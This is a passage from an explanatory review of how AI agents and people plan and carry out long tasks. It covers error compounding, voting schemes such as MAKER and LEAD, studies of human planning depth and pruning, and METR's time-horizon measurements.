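Choosing one action at a time also costs a lot of tokens, because the model has to read its instructions and the record so far before every action. If the instructions take *P* tokens and each step adds *t* tokens to the record, a task of *d* steps requires the model to read

$$dP + \frac{t\,d(d-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 5,000 tokens of instructions and 200 per step, that is 59,000 tokens for ten steps and about 1.5 million for a hundred. An agent that writes its full plan at the outset reads the instructions once, and again only when it has to replan.

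In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this saving reduces accuracy. Their agents searched databases or Wikipedia to answer about 3,000 questions, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. One version of each agent chose one operation at a time, such as a search. The other wrote a complete plan first and revised the remaining steps only if an operation failed. Both versions used the same instructions, tools and examples.

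Overall, the step-by-step version was no more accurate than the full-plan version and used two to three times as many tokens. On one database, GPT-5-mini answered 91.2% of questions correctly step by step, reading about 97,000 tokens per question, and 90.1% with full plans, reading about 21,000. Full plans saved tokens mostly by reducing how much the models read. GPT-5-mini also wrote less with full plans, while the other three models wrote more.

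Both versions were less accurate on questions that needed longer chains of operations, and in most settings the gap between them did not change with length. Making the tools less forgiving, so that more operations failed, also tended to reduce accuracy about equally for both. The main exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which was 15 to 17 percentage points less accurate step by step than with full plans on two of the databases. When working step by step, it often repeated a failed operation unchanged. On one of these databases, it repeated an operation in 29% of questions step by step and in 2% with full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan may prompt a model to try something else.

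Step-by-step planning did better in some of the Wikipedia tests. The model Qwen3 answered 61.5% of those questions correctly with step-by-step planning and 51.7% with full plans, perhaps because it is harder to plan a search before seeing the first results.

Full plans were not more accurate for most models, which suggests that choosing one action at a time was not the main cause of failure on these tasks. But the tasks were well defined, and the information did not change while the agent worked. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to keep its advantage in exploratory or fast-changing settings. Chen and colleagues think the result challenges the use of step-by-step planning by default, and note that it does not settle whether the better choice depends on how predictable the surroundings are.

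## How do small errors add up when a long plan is carried out?

An agent with a correct plan can still fail to follow it. The simplest model of this assumes that each step goes right with probability *p*, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that one wrong step ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

$$p^n.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the 20-step wedding trip succeeds 82% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Turning the formula round gives the longest task that an agent completes with a chosen success rate *s*:

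$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the task length an agent can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles it, and the smaller gain from 99.5% to 99.75% doubles it again. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the exponential growth METR measured in time horizons could therefore continue even while gains in single-step accuracy shrink.

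Repairing mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%. This raises the length of plan it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

The model also implies a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent 500 steps into a task is as likely to fail at the next step as one that has just begun. This prediction was wrong for many language models in a controlled test. A later section compares it with results on real tasks.

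### Adding up a list of numbers

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they gave language models both the plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. The plan was a series of these words, which the model received one per turn. For each word, it had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

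The tests covered openly available models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, which is inconsistent with an almost perfect first turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

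Larger models kept going for more turns, which is a little surprising because the task requires no knowledge beyond the dictionary and the smaller models could already do a single step. With at most four model sizes per family, Sinha and colleagues did not try to fit a formula to the trend. They suggest that larger networks may contain redundant circuits that correct one another's errors, but taking a majority vote over several answers from a smaller model did not reproduce the gain.

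### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's accuracy could fall in a longer conversation because there is more text to handle, or because the text contains the model's own earlier errors. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the record of earlier answers was fully correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm by itself. The more errors were inserted into the record, the further accuracy fell, an effect called *self-conditioning*. The proposed explanation is that training teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of the text before it, and after a run of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

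Larger model size reduced only one of the two effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still became less accurate as the share of errors in it rose.

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the record omits their earlier reasoning, so they work through each turn afresh. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps did not remove self-conditioning.

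Two other remedies gave mixed results. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up its context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models often failed at the check, sometimes through arithmetic mistakes. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, because in this task the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. That is not true of tasks like debugging a program or planning a wedding.

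Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words.

| Reasoning model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
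|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates in the last column are rough estimates, because they are calculated from the $p^n$ formula and a model may correct itself while it reasons. The models are from 2025, and their ranking may reflect how persistently each one works through a long list as much as how well it does arithmetic.

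Adding numbers is an unusually clean task, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading records of failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar occurred in about 48% of failures on the household tasks of ALFWorld, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, because a record of a run often can't show whether an agent that repeats a failed search is copying its own mistake or failing to generate a better one.

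### Starting again or checking each step

If an agent can tell at the end whether it has succeeded, it can start again after each failure. On average this takes

$$p^{-n}$$

attempts. At 99% accuracy, a 100-step task needs about 2.7 attempts, which is tolerable, but a 1,000-step task needs 23,000 attempts, or about 23 million steps if every attempt runs to the end.

If the agent instead checks every step and repeats it until it is right, each step takes $1/p$ tries on average, so the whole task takes $n/p$ tries on average. For the 1,000-step task, that is about 1,010 tries, plus the checks.

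Checks can be less frequent than this. An agent that checks after every *m* steps, and repeats only the last *m* when it finds a mistake, needs about $n\,p^{-m}$ steps. With a check every 69 steps, the 1,000-step task takes about 2,000 steps. The exponent now depends on the distance between checks rather than the length of the task, much as subgoals limit an exponential search to short segments.

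The benefit depends on being able to both recognise a wrong step and undo it. A non-refundable booking can't be undone, and in many other tasks a mistake becomes visible only much later, when a program crashes or a bus fails to arrive.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting where no direct check was available. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, a model working alone would complete it about once in $10^{456}$ attempts.

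The MAKER system makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The model receives no other history, so earlier mistakes cannot accumulate in its context. MAKER repeats each call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.

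Suppose that the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

At *p* = 0.999, requiring a lead of one vote leaves the error rate at one in a thousand. A lead of two reduces it to about one in a million, but the chance of completing the whole task without an error is still only 35%. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead allows a task about a thousand times longer with the same chance of success, so *k* has to grow only with the logarithm of *n*.

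The lead grows by $2p-1$ per vote on average, so a decision takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes. If each call covers *m* steps, and generating one step costs *c*, the total cost is approximately

$$\frac{c\,n\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

With one step per call, the number of calls grows in proportion to $n \ln n$, only slightly faster than the length of the task. At *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the million moves take about 3.15 million calls. The votes on each move can run in parallel, but the moves must run one after another.

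Assigning more steps to each call makes voting inefficient, because a long answer is useful only if every step in it is right. With *k* still at three, calls of 1,000 steps would take 2.7 times as much computation in total, and calls of 10,000 steps about 22,000 times as much. If a single call had to produce the entire solution, the computation would grow as $p^{-n}$, which is as impractical as restarting the whole task after each failure.

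Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random samples of moves. Small models without special training in reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones, and error rates stayed stable as the number of discs grew. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini as the most economical of the proprietary models and calculated that a lead of three would be enough. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

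Most moves were settled in the first three rounds of voting, but one took 18. The model was much more likely to make mistakes in a few positions than in others, for no obvious reason, which violates the assumption that errors are independent. To limit such cases, the system discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, while shorter ones were wrong about one time in a thousand. The discarded responses were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

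The experiment tests execution, not planning. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt and decided beforehand what would count as one step. The position of the discs also contains everything needed to choose the next move, so a call didn't need the history. Their method needs a task that someone has already divided into steps small enough that the right answer to each is the most likely one. They describe finding such a division automatically as an open problem, though early trials on multiplying large numbers looked promising.

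Voting worked well here but barely helped in the adding task, and the difference may be due to how much context the votes shared. In the adding task, the votes at each turn followed the same long conversation, so they could share the same mistake. MAKER's calls start with almost nothing in common except the position on the board. However, the two experiments also used different models and tasks, and nobody has isolated the effect of shared context.

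### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting lowers accuracy if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose a model gets one step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins 23% of the time. If it needs a lead of ten, the right answer wins less than 2% of the time. One such step is enough to make the whole task fail, even if the model gets every other step right.

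In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, the counter-swapping puzzle from the previous section. As in the million-move experiment, they supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each step. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on every step. On Checkers Jumping with 12 or more counters of each colour, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few.

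The models struggled mostly with updating the board rather than choosing the move. After a counter joined a long row of the same colour, o4-mini tended to write one counter too few and GPT-5.2 one too many. This looks like the miscounting that Monti and colleagues observed in Sokoban corridors. The discs in the Tower of Hanoi are individually numbered, which makes them easier to copy correctly. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the counters too, but did not test this.

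One remedy, LEAD, gives the model a little more context where it seems to need it. LEAD first prompts the model for the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the responses agree. If they don't, it prompts the model for several eight-step sequences, some starting from the current position and others from the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts a step already taken and chooses among the rest by vote.

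A step that is hard at the beginning of an answer can be easy in the middle of one. With 15 counters of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. A correct recent history can evidently improve accuracy, just as a history of mistakes can reduce it.

The table gives o4-mini's success rate over 50 runs, with the average number of tokens per run.

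| Counters of each colour | Moves | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14%, 0.3 million | 76%, 1.0 million | 100%, 3.8 million |
| 12 | 168 | 0%, 0.4 million | 16%, 1.3 million | 56%, 5.6 million |
| 13 | 195 | 0%, 0.5 million | 0%, 1.5 million | 76%, 7.0 million |

LEAD used about four to five times as many tokens as voting. It can also miss a hard step if all the first responses give the same wrong answer. To avoid this with GPT-5.2 and 17 counters of each colour, Pushkin and Abbé had to compare 70 responses at every step. The model then succeeded 80% of the time, but it used about 43.5 million tokens for 323 moves, 21 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

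The steps that caused trouble differed considerably from model to model. A vote among several models might therefore get many of them right at lower cost, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

### Is there an intrinsic limit?

In all these experiments, a more accurate model can carry out more steps. In *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Liao (2026) makes the stronger claim that any model that generates one token at a time and follows a single line of reasoning must eventually go wrong, even if the task offers no choices and the model has the knowledge to do it.

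Liao defines a model's *decision advantage*, $\rho$, as the probability of the correct conclusion given the model's internal state, minus the probability of its opposite. An advantage of 1 means certainty and 0 means a coin toss. The theorem assumes that each step makes the states of correct and incorrect lines of reasoning harder to tell apart, shrinking the difference to at most a fraction $\eta$ of what it was, where $\eta$ is less than 1. After *L* steps the advantage is then at most $\rho_0\,\eta^L$, so it falls below any chosen threshold $\tau$ once the reasoning is longer than

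$$L^* = \frac{\ln(\rho_0/\tau)}{-\ln \eta}.$$

With a starting advantage of 0.9, a threshold of 0.1 and $\eta$ = 0.99, the critical length is 219 steps. With $\eta$ = 0.9999, it is about 22,000 steps.

Multiplying by $\eta$ at every step produces exponential decay, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether real models lose a fixed share of the difference each time. Liao acknowledges that the paper doesn't derive this assumption and calls it an idealisation. It is far from obvious that the assumption holds for a language model, because the text written so far helps determine the next token. If one line of reasoning contains "the total is 412" and another "the total is 421", that difference stays in the context and does not fade by 1% with each new token. A model may misread the number later, but it may also read it correctly.

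Even if the assumption holds, the theorem sets no particular limit, because $L^*$ grows without bound as $\eta$ approaches 1 and Liao gives no general way to calculate $\eta$ for an actual model. The theorem also excludes backtracking, resets and any outside signal that could remove accumulated uncertainty, so it doesn't apply to an agent that runs a program's tests after each change.

Liao concludes that long reasoning has to consist of short segments, with the results consolidated between them. One supporting experiment simulates a task with a single correct sequence of actions and no feedback before the end. Dividing the sequence at known landmarks made the number of attempts depend on the length of the longest segment instead of the whole sequence. This task is the combination lock again, so the result shows how hard a sequence is to find, but not whether a language model becomes unstable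 while following one.

Liao also reports sharp drops in performance on long tasks in TextWorld, a collection of text-based games, and describes them as consistent with the theorem. But the $p^n$ model also predicts a steep decline, without assuming any intrinsic limit beyond the language model's present accuracy. Shorter segments are not always better. Pushkin and Abbé found that one step per call generally worked better than longer segments, but on the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles GPT-5.2 did better when it could write as many steps as it chose before starting afresh.

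## How do people plan ahead with limited mental computation?

People make long plans with very little computation. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that brain recordings show people simulating future states step by step, at about 0.8 seconds per state. This process, they say, probably corresponds to the conscious experience of planning. At that speed, a person can consider about 75 states in a minute, but looking two steps ahead with ten options at each decision means considering 110. The recordings also show a faster process, with 0.04 to 0.2 seconds between steps, but nobody knows whether it plays the same role. Either way, people making long plans have to ignore almost the whole search tree.

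### Inferring plans from choices

Researchers can't observe planning directly, so they usually model several planning methods and compare how well each predicts people's choices. The most influential experiment of this kind is the *two-step task*. A participant picks symbol A or B. A usually leads to the left-hand screen and B to the right-hand one, but sometimes the reverse happens. The participant then makes a second choice, which may pay money.

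Suppose A unexpectedly leads to the right-hand screen and the second choice is rewarded. Someone who just repeats rewarded actions will pick A again, while someone who plans will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to the right-hand screen. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues found that people's choices were a mixture of the two patterns.

Later work made this result harder to interpret. Some sophisticated forms of learning without planning can also produce the switch to B, and people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can look as if they aren't planning. A good fit therefore shows only that a model fit the data better than the other models tested. Response times and eye movements provide a partial check.

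### Stopping at a large loss

*Pruning* means dropping a branch of the search tree without looking further along it. Chess programs such as Deep Blue prune a move only after showing that it is worse than one they have already examined, so they lose nothing by it. People seem to prune less carefully. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people stop thinking about a sequence of actions once they reach a large loss in it.

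In one experiment, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. In each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each move had a fixed gain or loss. The volunteers had to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves from a random starting box, with 256 possible sequences when there were eight moves.

A few moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. In the group that could lose 140, people could always do equally well by avoiding the large loss, so pruning the sequences that contained it didn't lower the best total they could reach. In the other groups, pruning could lower that total substantially. With a loss of 70, for example, the best three moves from one box lost 70, lost another 20 and then gained 140, for a total of +50. The best sequence that avoided the large loss totalled −20.

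In Huys and colleagues' model, a person's search can stop after any move, and everything beyond that point then counts as zero. The model has one stopping probability for large losses and another for all other moves. If the search stops after the large loss 60% of the time and nowhere else, the better sequence has an average estimated value of

$$-70 + 0.4 \times (-20 + 140) = -22,$$

which makes it look slightly worse than the sequence worth −20.

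For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated stopping probability was higher after a large loss than after other moves. This probability did not differ reliably between groups, although pruning cost some groups much more than others. Huys and colleagues conclude that this kind of pruning is a reflex. Their best model, which also included an attraction to boxes that had paid well in the past, predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model that evaluated every sequence.

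People might also avoid these sequences because they dislike losses, rather than because they cut their search short. The volunteers did weigh a large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but when Huys and colleagues accounted for this, adding pruning still improved the model.

People also narrow their search by concentrating on their own plans. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* describes an experiment in which participants looked for a winning move near the end of a game won by getting several pieces in a row. They could first try out moves on a spare board, which let the researchers count the moves they considered. The number stayed small, and accuracy fell much more slowly than the positions' complexity rose. Participants concentrated on winning sequences that their last move had made possible, so they tended to miss the opponent's winning moves.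 In simulations of these endgames, this shortcut still did better than the other strategies tested.

### Looking a few steps ahead and relying on habit

A search can also stop at a chosen depth and use past experience to estimate the rest. In the *plan-until-habit* model, which Mehdi Keramati and colleagues proposed in 2016, the estimated value of a sequence of *k* actions is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k + V_{\text{habit}}(s_k).$$

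The first *k* terms are the rewards the person works out by thinking ahead. The last term is a habitual value for the state reached, which the person learned from earlier visits. A commuter who finds a street closed might plan a route to a familiar junction and then go home the usual way without thinking about it. Game programs do much the same when they stop searching and use a value function.

According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the model reproduces how people plan less deeply under time pressure and gradually shift from planning to habit with practice. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* attributes this shift to the falling value of further thought. Looking another step ahead is useful only if it might change the decision, which becomes less likely as habitual values become more accurate. An experienced planner should therefore search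 less deeply.

People can also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required looking one to eight steps ahead. The researchers compared each participant's first plan, up to the first time they turned back, with the plans of programs that looked one to eight steps ahead. For each of the eight required depths, the program that most often matched participants best looked only as far ahead as the problem required.

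### Thinking longer where it helps

People can also save computation by using it on the decisions where it matters most. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, looked for this pattern in 519 million moves from 12.49 million games on the website Lichess.

For every position, the chess program Stockfish found the move that looks best after a one-step search and the move that looks best after a search to depth 15. The deeper search then estimated the chance of winning after each move. The difference between those two chances is the *benefit of computation*. For example, if the one-step search picks a pawn capture that leaves a 10% chance of winning and the deeper search picks a move that leaves a 50% chance, the benefit is 0.4. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

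Players thought longer where the benefit was higher. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on positions with a benefit of 0.4 than on positions with none. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The benefit had a modestly larger effect on stronger players' thinking time.

A player can't know this benefit before thinking about the position. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similarly good and their true values are uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer in uncertain positions even when the deeper search chose the same move as the shallow one.

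Thinking also uses up clock time. In the games, the loss in winning chances from using time grew faster than in proportion to the time used, and was greater when little time was left. If the loss grew with the square of the time, a benefit four times as large would justify thinking only twice as long. Players' thinking times levelled off in a similar way as the benefit increased. But under the calculated best policy, players would move steadily faster as the clock ran down. Real players were slowest in the middle of their available time, perhaps because they had prepared their opening moves.

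Players could produce much the same pattern by slowing down whenever a position looked complicated, so these results do not show that players calculate whether more thinking is worth the time. Russek and colleagues do not claim that they do.

### Planning depth in 4-in-a-row

Simple laboratory tasks leave little room for deep planning, while chess is so complicated that researchers struggle to model individual players. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a game of intermediate difficulty called 4-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ positions in which play can continue.

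One model of a human player scores a position by adding up the weights of the patterns in it, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. It then builds a search tree by repeatedly exploring the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, dropping low-scoring moves. To produce human-like mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and leaves out some patterns at random.

The model predicted 41% of moves not used for fitting when it was fitted to each of 40 players. The model also partly predicted how long players thought and where they looked. Observers who watched short sequences of play could tell the model from people only 55% of the time, where chance was 50%.

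In an experiment on learning, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their ratings rose by about 90 points, enough to win roughly 63% of games against an opponent at their original level. Their estimated planning depth, the length of the best line of play in the model's search tree, rose by about one move, and they overlooked fewer patterns. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 points of the gain and better attention for 46. How players weighted the patterns did not improve.

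People did not always play better when they planned further ahead. In another experiment, increasing the time limit from 5 to 20 seconds per move added about 0.6 of a move to their estimated planning depth but did not improve their play. They overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which may have cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

Planning depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. In both settings, players did not slow down as their depth increased. The absolute depth is less certain. The model usually estimates four to six moves, which is higher than players' own reports and earlier estimates, partly because the model often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. A rule that stops the search earlier lowers the estimated depth, but depth still increases with experience.

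The model also seems to search too much. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* gives an average of 636 search steps per move for the fitted players, which corresponds to a depth of about five. Even at 0.04 seconds per step, each move would take about 25 seconds, and at 0.8 seconds per step, more than eight minutes. People may consider several moves at once, or they may reach similar choices with much less search.

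### Search and pattern recognition in chess

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether chess experts look further ahead or recognise more. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched. When he asked them to reconstruct positions from memory, the stronger players placed more pieces correctly.

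In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions to the chess memory test. Players reconstructed real positions better than scrambled ones. Chase and Simon proposed that players remember *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it. Experts may also associate chunks with typical moves, which would help them find good moves with little search.

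Other experiments suggest that search contributes to expertise. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe studies in which players chose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards. These conditions, which researchers expected to disrupt search more than recognition, affected experts more than novices. Direct comparisons of how deeply experts and novices search have given conflicting results. One proposed compromise is that players progress from novice to expert through better search, then from expert to grandmaster through better pattern recognition.

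The 4-in-a-row results suggest that recognizing patterns and looking ahead support each other. Experts were better at remembering the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper recognition lets experts evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead. The psychologist Fernand Gobet made a similar argument about chess in 1997. In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the new study, Gobet and Waters (2023) describe 4-in-a-row as relatively simple, which limits what the study can show about chess. Chess has many patterns that are less obvious and take years to learn, so knowledge may explain more of the difference between its players.

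The finding that people plan more deeply with practice seems to contradict the habit model, which predicts shallower planning. Task size may explain the difference. In a small task, people return to the same states until they know how good each one is. In a game with $10^{16}$ positions, they keep meeting new ones, so practice can make search faster but not unnecessary. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying only the number of states.

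### Simplifying the problem

All these methods search a given tree, but people can also plan with a simpler version of the problem. With 30 yes-or-no facts, dynamic programming needed about 200 billion evaluations to plan the wedding trip. Considering only the six most important facts reduces that to 12,800. The resulting plan may be slightly worse, or much worse if the traveller ignores a crucial fact, such as whether the last bus has left.

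In 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues proposed that people choose a simplification by balancing these effects:

$$\text{value of a simplification} = \text{value of the resulting plan} - \text{cost of the details it includes}.$$

In one study, people found their way through mazes containing several obstacles and then reported how aware they had been of each one. They reported being more aware of obstacles that mattered for planning a good route than of those that did not. They seemed to plan with a partial picture of the maze even though they could see all of it.

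The theory describes which details are worth including but not how people find them. Calculating the value of every possible simplification would take more work than solving the original problem. People must use some quicker method, perhaps starting with an obvious route and then taking into account any obstacles that block it.

### Choosing subgoals

People also divide plans into parts. Known subgoals can turn an exponential search into a linear one, but a convenient subgoal may make the route longer. For example, a search for an eight-step route with ten options per step covers 100 million sequences. Going through a known landmark after four steps might make the route nine steps long, but searching the two parts separately would cover only $10^4 + 10^5 = 110{,}000$ sequences.

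Carlos Correa and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people choose subgoals by weighing the quality of a solution against the computation needed to find it. Their participants moved around small networks of connected locations and reported which locations they would use as subgoals. The answers fitted this account better than rival theories that ignored the computation planning requires. The best fit came from a simple rule of choosing a location that lies on many of the shortest routes between other places, such as a central railway station. This rule often picks subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning, so people could use it without calculating the trade-off.

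### Projects that last for weeks

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that take seconds or minutes, with fixed rules and a clear goal. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that laboratory tasks are usually quick to learn and not very motivating, and that whether the results hold in everyday settings is still unclear. Even for chess, no theory yet explains step by step how a person arrives at a move. There is also no such theory for projects that take weeks, in which people sleep, forget, change their goals and learn things the original plan didn't include.

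People also do some of the planning for a long project outside their heads. They can write down unfinished tasks and rejected options, much as a search program stores the states it has reached. The spare board in the game experiment served a similar purpose, because players could look at a position instead of imagining it.

Dividing the work lets people make progress on several parts at once, as separate computers did in Montgomery and Durfee's planner. Division saves less time when the parts affect one another. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* people has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 pairs for five people and 1,225 for fifty.

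Even with these aids, people tend to underestimate how long a project will take, which psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked university students to predict when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Their average worst-case estimate, 49 days, was also too short.

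One possible reason is that people imagine a single sequence of steps in which everything goes well. A project with 20 stages, each with a 95% chance of finishing on time, has only a 36% chance of finishing on time if any delay postpones the end. Buehler and colleagues found that students usually thought about their plans for the current task and paid little attention to how long earlier ones had taken. In another of their experiments, students who first had to relate past assignments to the current one did not make overly optimistic predictions on average.

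## Do longer tasks get harder for people and AI systems in the same way?

Researchers can compare people with AI systems on work that takes hours only if both have attempted the same tasks, of many lengths. Most analyses so far use METR's tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's original collection has 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person less than a minute, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One, which takes about an hour, is to infer from examples how to convert some data and write a program to do it. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. Every task is scored automatically.

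METR measured how long the tasks take by timing skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, these people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks, METR had to rely on estimates.

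Each AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, and *β* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting the formula to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

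If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this well, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Across the models in the original study, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon.

On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, an agent may reliably succeed at some and reliably fail at others, rather than have even odds on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had even odds on every task, six independent runs of a task would all have ended the same way only 3% of the time.

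### From one hour to more than sixteen

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. It has grown faster since.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (3 hours 34 minutes on the larger task suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes (larger suite) |
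| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | measured in spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about twelvefold in a year, which is a doubling roughly every 100 days.

The individual figures are much less certain than the direction of the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by more than half, although the model had not changed. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to the curve fitting that cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The table's January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate that correction.

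METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks near that length, including some that the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. If a model solves most of those, the data would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 100. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, follows METR in leaving such models out of its trend line.

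### A half-life for AI agents

The $p^n$ model gives every step of a plan the same chance of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to every minute that a person would need for the task. If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$ per minute, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

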